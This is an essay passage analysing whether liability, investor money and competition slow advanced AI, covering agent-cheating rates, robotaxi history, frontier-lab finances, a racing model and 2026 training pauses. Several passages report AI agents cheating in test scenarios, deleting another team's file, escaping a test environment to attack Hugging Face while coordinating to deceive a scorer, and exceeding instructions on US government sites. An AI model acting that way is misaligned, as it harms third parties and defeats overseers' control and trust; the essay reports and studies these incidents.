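| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences ought to matter to a buyer who pays for the damage. If a task saves $20 and the buyer bears the whole loss, GPT-6.2 Astra is worth using as long as the average act of cheating costs less than $2,500. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the limit is about $32. But if other people bear nine tenths of the loss, the limits rise to $25,000 and about $320, and the buyer has much less reason to pay extra for the better-behaved model. This assumes that agents cheat as often in the buyer's work as in Gray Swan's scenarios, which may be far from true. The estimated cheating rates are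 also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The tracker is too new to have affected sales. Until now, most public safety data have come from the developers themselves, as InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), so buyers had little independent information to act on. Developers seem to be improving. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customer demand may be one reason. Another is that a model that cheats on its training tasks fails to learn what its developer wanted to teach it.

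Sales figures would be hard to interpret because OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the seven models that cheated least, also sell some of the most capable models. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

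Large organisations face a further problem, because the manager who chooses an agent may bear none of the loss it causes. In the case of the deleted file, the team that gave the agent the job got its free space, another team lost its work, and the company bore the whole loss.

### Twenty years of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best test of whether errors, liability and insurance limit autonomy, because their mistakes are visible and the law on road accidents is old. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The law professor Marchant (2020) recounts that the car had enough time to stop, but Uber had disabled its automatic braking system and the human operator was watching a television show. Herzberg's relatives sued, and Uber quickly settled on undisclosed terms. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020.

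Regulators can act through permits faster than courts can through lawsuits. In August 2023 California regulators allowed Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* recounts that a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle days later. On 2 October another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her along the road. According to a report quoted in the blog post *How safe are self-driving cars?* (2023), federal safety regulators announced an investigation of Cruise's nearly 600 vehicles on 17 October, and California suspended the company's driverless operations a week later.

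Cruise had talked a great deal about safety, but an article in Scientific American concluded that the company apparently gave it little priority in important decisions. The suspension cost Cruise far more than compensating one injured person would have, because the company lost the income from every ride it could no longer offer. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

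Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla, and conclude that the safer companies did better because they were safer. Cruise's suspension makes this at least partly convincing in its case. But General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Waymo also had a very rich parent and an early start. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from those of money and engineering skill.

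Waymo kept expanding, but its caution caused problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of its cars stopped at dark junctions and requested help from human staff faster than the staff could respond. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury. A city supervisor still called for a hearing. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, but these deaths rarely lead to hearings.

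By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and had raised $16 billion to expand to more cities, including London and Tokyo. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still cited resistance to self-driving cars, despite their being safer than human drivers, as an example of people protecting the status quo at society's expense. Public pressure can therefore exceed the actual harm, although liability can also fall short of it. Together, these pressures delayed driverless taxis by years and helped to remove a careless company, but they did not prevent cars from becoming autonomous.

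### Whether the brakes reach development

Cruise's suspension limited the development of its cars as well as their use, because a self-driving car has to learn on real roads. A suspension would have the same effect on any system that must learn from patients, passengers or customers. Language models depend much less on this kind of learning, because developers can train them in data centres on programming and mathematics, where a computer checks the answers and a failed attempt hurts nobody.

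Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument about AI's effects would hold even if developers could speed up AI methods without limit. They do not claim that slow adoption will stop laboratory progress, and they mostly approve of regulating AI's use instead of its development. They exclude military AI, where secrecy and rivalry between states may matter more than liability.

An AI system can make serious mistakes before any customer has the chance to refuse it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face could in principle seek compensation from OpenAI, but caution among buyers could not have prevented the attack.

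The adoption rule is especially favourable to a frontier developer that uses agents for its own research. The developer's saving *v* includes a lead over its rivals, it needs no driving permit or hospital approval, and it would bear only a small part of any widespread harm from the resulting models. The brakes are therefore weakest on the work that does most to advance AI. Even where the brakes are strong, they give developers a reason to make agents more reliable, which lets customers leave them unsupervised for longer.

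## Can investors and costs stop frontier development?

A frontier developer can use agents in its own research without waiting for cautious customers to adopt them, but it still has to pay for the computers. It spends most of that money before the new model earns anything, so it needs lenders and shareholders who expect future revenue. If they lose that confidence, the developer can't build the next model.

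This limit can stay hidden for years. Suppose each generation of models costs three times as much to develop as the last but brings in only twice as much revenue after running costs.

| Generation | Cost to develop | Revenue after running costs | Profit on this generation | Cash left after paying for the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1bn | $3bn | $2bn | $0 |
| Second | $3bn | $6bn | $3bn | −$3bn |
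| Third | $9bn | $12bn | $3bn | −$15bn |
| Fourth | $27bn | $24bn | −$3bn | −$57bn |

The second and third generations are profitable, but the developer loses more and more cash while it sells them because it is already paying for a bigger successor. An investor who sees only the losses can't tell whether the business is healthy. The fifth generation would cost $81 billion and bring in $48 billion, and investors who expected this would refuse to fund it.

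### What a frontier model costs

The final training run is the smallest part of the cost of frontier development. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates of this part by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, counting electricity and the share of the chips' working life that the run uses up. By these estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Costs have roughly doubled each year since then, a little slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth since 2016 that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reported. That paper projected runs of more than $1 billion by 2027. Developers disclose so little that one may already have spent that much without outsiders knowing.

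Research costs much more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. If the proportion still holds, a developer that spends several hundred million dollars on a final run also spends several billion on research.

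Building a typical data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that $10 billion paid for answering customers rather than developing models, but both need the same kind of hardware.

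### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's securities filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating loss of $567 million after a $974 million profit the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute contracts. The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit.

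The commitments are more worrying than the loss. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The payments aren't all due at once, because some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. Forlini (2026) explained this in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, when the commitments were smaller.

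Whether Anthropic can pay for its compute depends on how fast its revenue grows. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending is quadrupling every year. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by 4.7, just enough to stay ahead of compute spending. If growth fell to 20% a quarter, Anthropic would be taking in about $140 billion a year by late 2027 and spending about $160 billion a year on compute alone.

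OpenAI is closer to that position. Its annualized revenue (revenue from a recent short period, projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". It reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last nearly three years at the current rate, but its compute spending has been tripling annually.

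Investors seem to be choosing between frontier developers more than abandoning them. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations last quarter. The company cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it. Anthropic, by contrast, raised a record $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. AI shares in general have fallen, though, and one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble".

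Investors are not demanding less autonomous products either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes from the company's prospectus that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors bought shares anyway. They may limit how fast Anthropic can spend, but they have given it no reason to prefer tools to agents.

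### Borrowing against future demand

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle build much of the hardware that frontier developers rent. Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that by June the five companies had raised $255 billion from investors, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025.

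Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Oracle need outside money because their capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown by only 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for another two years, spending would be 1.9 times cash flow, and investors or savings would have to cover nearly half of it. Epoch AI presents these figures as extrapolations, not forecasts, and the timing varies by company. Oracle's spending already exceeds its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

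A developer with a short financial record can borrow through its suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips. Anthropic promised to lease the chips for five years. A company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion against that promise, buys the chips and uses Anthropic's payments to repay its lenders. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

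The interest rates show what lenders think of the risk. They accepted 5.75% on $24 billion, most of the debt that Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the lenders who accepted the lower rate also get their money back first.

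Lenders provided nearly $50 billion, including loans for five data centres, for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But sites with permits and large power connections are scarce, and American voters have begun to reject data centres.

This is good evidence that lenders will provide money while demand is rising, but weaker evidence of what they would do in a downturn. A supplier's guarantee moves the risk to the supplier. If several developers missed their payments together, Broadcom and Google would face losses just as orders for their chips fell, and they would probably stop guaranteeing new loans. The guarantees therefore make funding less likely to stop in any given year, but could make it stop more suddenly if it does.

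### The collapses of 1973 and the late 1980s

AI has lost its funders twice before. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), found that the field had fallen far short of its promises. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Programs that solved toy problems therefore failed on real ones.

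British funders withdrew most of their support, and substantial AI research continued at only a few universities. The American military research agency DARPA also cut its AI spending in the 1970s, partly because Congress wanted defence money spent on work with a clear military use. Research on general-purpose robots suffered badly. Researchers in Edinburgh kept developing logic programming, and a group at Stanford built expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Large-scale British funding returned in 1983, ten years after the report, when the government responded to a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers.

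Expert systems were the next disappointment. Companies bought them in the 1980s and found that the rules were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar cases. The market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for AI programs, collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose computers had matched their performance. DARPA cut AI funding again, and Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its most ambitious goals.

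Work on neural networks, the method behind today's models, continued. In 1989 a team at Bell Labs published a network that read handwritten postal codes, and banks used its successors to read cheques in the 1990s. Investors returned in large numbers only after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Investment took about 25 years to recover, although useful AI kept improving during that time under names such as speech recognition and machine learning.

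The funding collapses of 1973 and 1987 did not permanently limit AI, but the researchers who kept working needed little more than a salary and an ordinary computer. Nobody can continue today's largest training runs on that budget. The earlier funders, however, gave up on systems that mostly did not work outside narrow settings, whereas customers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. A crash could now come even if the technology works, because it could still earn less than its builders borrowed.

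### Cheaper to use, dearer to train

AI prices are falling, but that may not remove the problem. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling between tenfold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold a year on another.

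All these figures are for using a trained model. That price can fall because chips improve, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, or the seller accepts a thinner profit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest comparable estimate for training. It found that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is about a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The largest training runs still became more expensive because developers used the savings to train better models.

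Lower prices bring in customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing three- to fourfold. But lower prices also give developers less time to recover the cost of a new model. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

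Imitators make this worse for investors. If most of a model's cost goes to finding out what works, a rival that learns the results can avoid much of that cost. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent only $141 million on research compute in a year, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Denain and Wu found the evidence on imitation inconclusive, since the Chinese developer Z.ai divided its spending much as OpenAI had. Still, the easier a frontier model is to copy, the less reason investors have to fund it. Imitators would also slow down if the frontier did, because they would have less to copy.

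### If the money stops

A crash could end the push towards more advanced AI. Developers could cancel their largest training runs, chipmakers could stop expanding and researchers could take other jobs. Investors who had lost hundreds of billions of dollars might avoid the field for a generation, as many did after the 1980s.

The other reading is that a crash would only delay the largest training runs, because the published methods, trained models and chips would survive. Lenders who took over a bankrupt developer's machines would want to rent them out, and a buyer who paid half the original price could charge about half the rent. The supply also extends beyond the chips used by frontier developers, which Epoch AI estimates probably account for less than half of AI compute. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, this cheap supply would last for years, not decades.

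The second reading fits the evidence better. If methods kept improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, a developer whose training budget fell by 90% could match its previous best model after a little over two years. If its budget stopped growing instead, progress that now takes a year would take about 20 months. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because researchers made those improvements while their budgets for experiments were growing. AI agents that do part of the research could offset some of the loss, but they need compute too.

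A crash would also hurt some developers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors to expand, whereas Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could fund a smaller programme from their other businesses, and governments could use taxes. Investors can therefore force a company out of frontier development and slow the rest, but they are unlikely to stop it altogether unless these larger companies and governments also lose interest.

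## Why developers find it hard to hold back alone

A frontier developer that can pay for its next model may still have reasons to wait, such as an unfixed fault in its last one. But if its rivals carry on, it may lose the lead by waiting, without making anyone safer. Every developer can then end up moving faster than any of them would like.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

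A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then has two options:

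- If it overtakes, its AI works with probability of about *s* − *d*, so the outcome is worth *s* − *d*.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the outcome is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).

A rival benefits from overtaking the leader when *s* − *d* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader loses the race if it takes more precautions than *d*/*e*, and adds risk without any benefit if it takes fewer. It therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

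With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.4, and disaster follows with probability 60%. The runner-up could win by dropping to 0.2, but it would then have only a 20% chance of success. That is no better for it than letting the leader win, because the leader has a 40% chance of success and the runner-up values the leader's success half as much as its own. With enmity of 1, the leader must lower *s* to 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. Nobody in this race wants a disaster or misjudges the danger. The leader would be more careful if it could trust the runner-up not to overtake it by being less careful.

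### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when luck decides how capable each team is. They drew each capability at random from between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
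|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to come first among many.

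More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result, and usually it wouldn't. It has a much stronger reason to cut the corner if it knows a rival is just behind. Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as danger rising with knowledge, but their detailed results don't always fit that summary. Ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but when enmity is low, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only about itself, as the first two rows show.

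Nobody can measure *e* or *d* for a real company, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has only one race, one winner and one decision about safety. Real developers release models every few months, so they can watch their rivals and be more cautious when their rivals are. They have customers who may pay more for a reliable product, employees who may leave over a reckless one, and governments that can punish them for unreliable or reckless products. All of this could make a real race safer than the model's. But a team in the model counts only its own loss in a disaster, not the losses of everybody outside the race.

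The model predicts that a developer will be more cautious when it is well ahead, become less cautious when a rival catches up, and prefer a limit on all developers to a limit on itself alone. These predictions can be compared with events.

### Google, Anthropic and the arrival of ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers described the chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and wanted to release it, but executives refused, citing safety and fairness. Google presented a successor, LaMDA, in 2021 and kept that from the public too. Two of Meena's researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left that year and founded Character.AI.

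Google had been cautious about chatbots for roughly three years when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A few weeks later, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers could damage a company of Google's size more than a start-up. They still announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

This fits the prediction that caution fades when a rival catches up. But Google also had a business reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens the advertising beside search results. Some of what looked like restraint may have been reluctance to compete with its own search business.

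Anthropic is a clearer example because it had no older business to protect. It trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint delayed its own product by about a year but did not stop OpenAI from starting the rush.

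Developers have also withheld models because of what people might do with them. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months, and two graduate students reproduced it before its release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a tool as good at finding flaws. A head start of a few months can be very useful for this. But restricting who can use a model limits its use more than the development of the next one, because the developer's own staff can still use it for research.

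### Commitments that depend on what rivals do

In 2023, developers began writing down what safeguards they would need before building or releasing more dangerous models. These documents have since made the safeguards depend more openly on what competitors do. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI's conditions for doing so included publicly acknowledging the change.

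The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers OpenAI would test for before a release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service instead.

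Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The revised policy dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic said instead that it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping while its competitors continued would help nobody.

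That condition closely resembles the leader's rule in the race model, where a team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. By stating it, the company also admits what it was likely to do anyway. An unconditional promise to stop requires no sacrifice until it applies, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point was getting closer. Outsiders who had counted on the 2023 policy to slow the whole race were relying on a commitment that one company could remove by publishing a new document.

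### From July to the White House accord

Many people inside these companies have asked for outside help to slow them all down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 leaders and researchers at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SmarterX. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

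OpenAI slowed down first. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face that month, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might cross the most serious cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

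Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the decision. She argued that the point of pacing is to give developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not to wait for a fixed period. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that there was no assurance that rivals would follow. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called for a pause in 2023, had made a similar objection in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), saying that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

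OpenAI launched Astra less than three weeks after the August announcement, but the delay had produced some real changes. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Lehane also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when it could not make a system safe enough, and called for shared standards on when to do so.

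In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that methods for aligning and monitoring AI were still too weak for developers to go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as Mink reported. He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory, but did not say what should trigger a pause or how long it should last. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who thought they would fall behind if they slowed down but would risk losing control of AI if they pressed ahead.

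In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

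Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with rivals such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step but did not commit to slowing down alone, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

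OpenAI announced another pause in training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. The company resumed training four weeks later, on 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

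President Donald Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes", saying that the United States was leading China. Instead, on 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia as participants in the meeting.

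The accord is voluntary. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) describes it as morally binding, though the White House left open the possibility of turning it into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That summary is harsh but mostly fair about the accord's effect on speed, because audits can make a company more careful without slowing it down.

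The audits could still matter later. In the race model, a developer cuts its precautions because it expects a rival to do so, and an outside auditor could show that the rival has not. This differs from information about a rival's capabilities, which usually made the modelled race more dangerous. But an auditor won't reassure a company's competitors much if the company chooses and pays the auditor and the findings stay private.

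### Two announcements on 30 November

Anthropic became the second frontier developer to announce a delay of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeated the case for slowing down and set out principles for a federal law. He also announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

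Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 others were making the same move.

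Anthropic adopted a further rule that is unusual because it restricts the company's own researchers. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at improving later models. Neither customers nor courts had put much pressure on the company over that internal use. But the wait is less than a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, which is perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

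On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

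OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. A single number would be convenient for an agreement, and Pachocki has published OpenAI's own scores. But companies could also use the scores to see more exactly how far ahead or behind they are. In the race model, that knowledge can lead them to cut corners if no agreement binds them.

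Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) pointed out that the proposal sets no initial limit, names nobody to check compliance and includes no penalty. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". For now, he is right that it limits nothing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the company was not offering to stop if its rivals rejected the proposal.

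A year earlier, OpenAI had already written that research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. In the meantime it had paused twice, both times after its own agents had misbehaved. Its actions have been tied more closely to incidents than to its warnings about superintelligence.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that it paused in September "at a real competitive cost", but it has not quantified this. It kept selling its existing models while training stopped, so any loss would mostly affect later products. Its revenue barely grew that autumn, and GPT-6.2 disappointed customers in November. The lost month of training may have contributed, as may stronger rivals and price cuts, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

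Constantin quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up almost half of it. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

The delay could lose Anthropic a lot of revenue. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% and the delay set that growth back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The true loss is probably well below that, because existing models will continue to sell and improve while customers wait, and Anthropic can use some of the idle computers to serve customers.

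The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan reported. Investors may have liked the caution or expected lower spending. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which it has not confirmed. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which of these mattered, but the rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders will automatically force a developer to race.

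It is harder to know what would have happened without the announcement. Large training runs are often delayed because chips arrive late or experiments fail, and a company could present an unavoidable delay as a voluntary one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could in principle find out whether a delay was voluntary, which is one reason Amodei's first step matters.

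### A race to the top, or good business?

Amodei thinks competition can also make developers more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When a company attracts good staff by adopting a responsible practice, its competitors have a reason to copy it. He stresses that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

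In the race model, this would make precautions slow a developer less. Suppose better staff and more loyal customers help a developer recover half the time it loses to precautions. The score becomes *c* − *s*/2, so the runner-up has to cut its safety by 2*d* instead of *d* to overtake. The leader can then choose *s* = 2*d*/*e*. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the probability of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

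There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023. By Amodei's account, the White House accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised 17 days earlier. But adopting a framework or accepting an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than losing a month, and Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened their frameworks when competition made them burdensome.

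Delays have spread less well so far. OpenAI first slowed down more than three months before Anthropic did, so it was not following Anthropic's example. A day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind publicly credited a leap in the performance of its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

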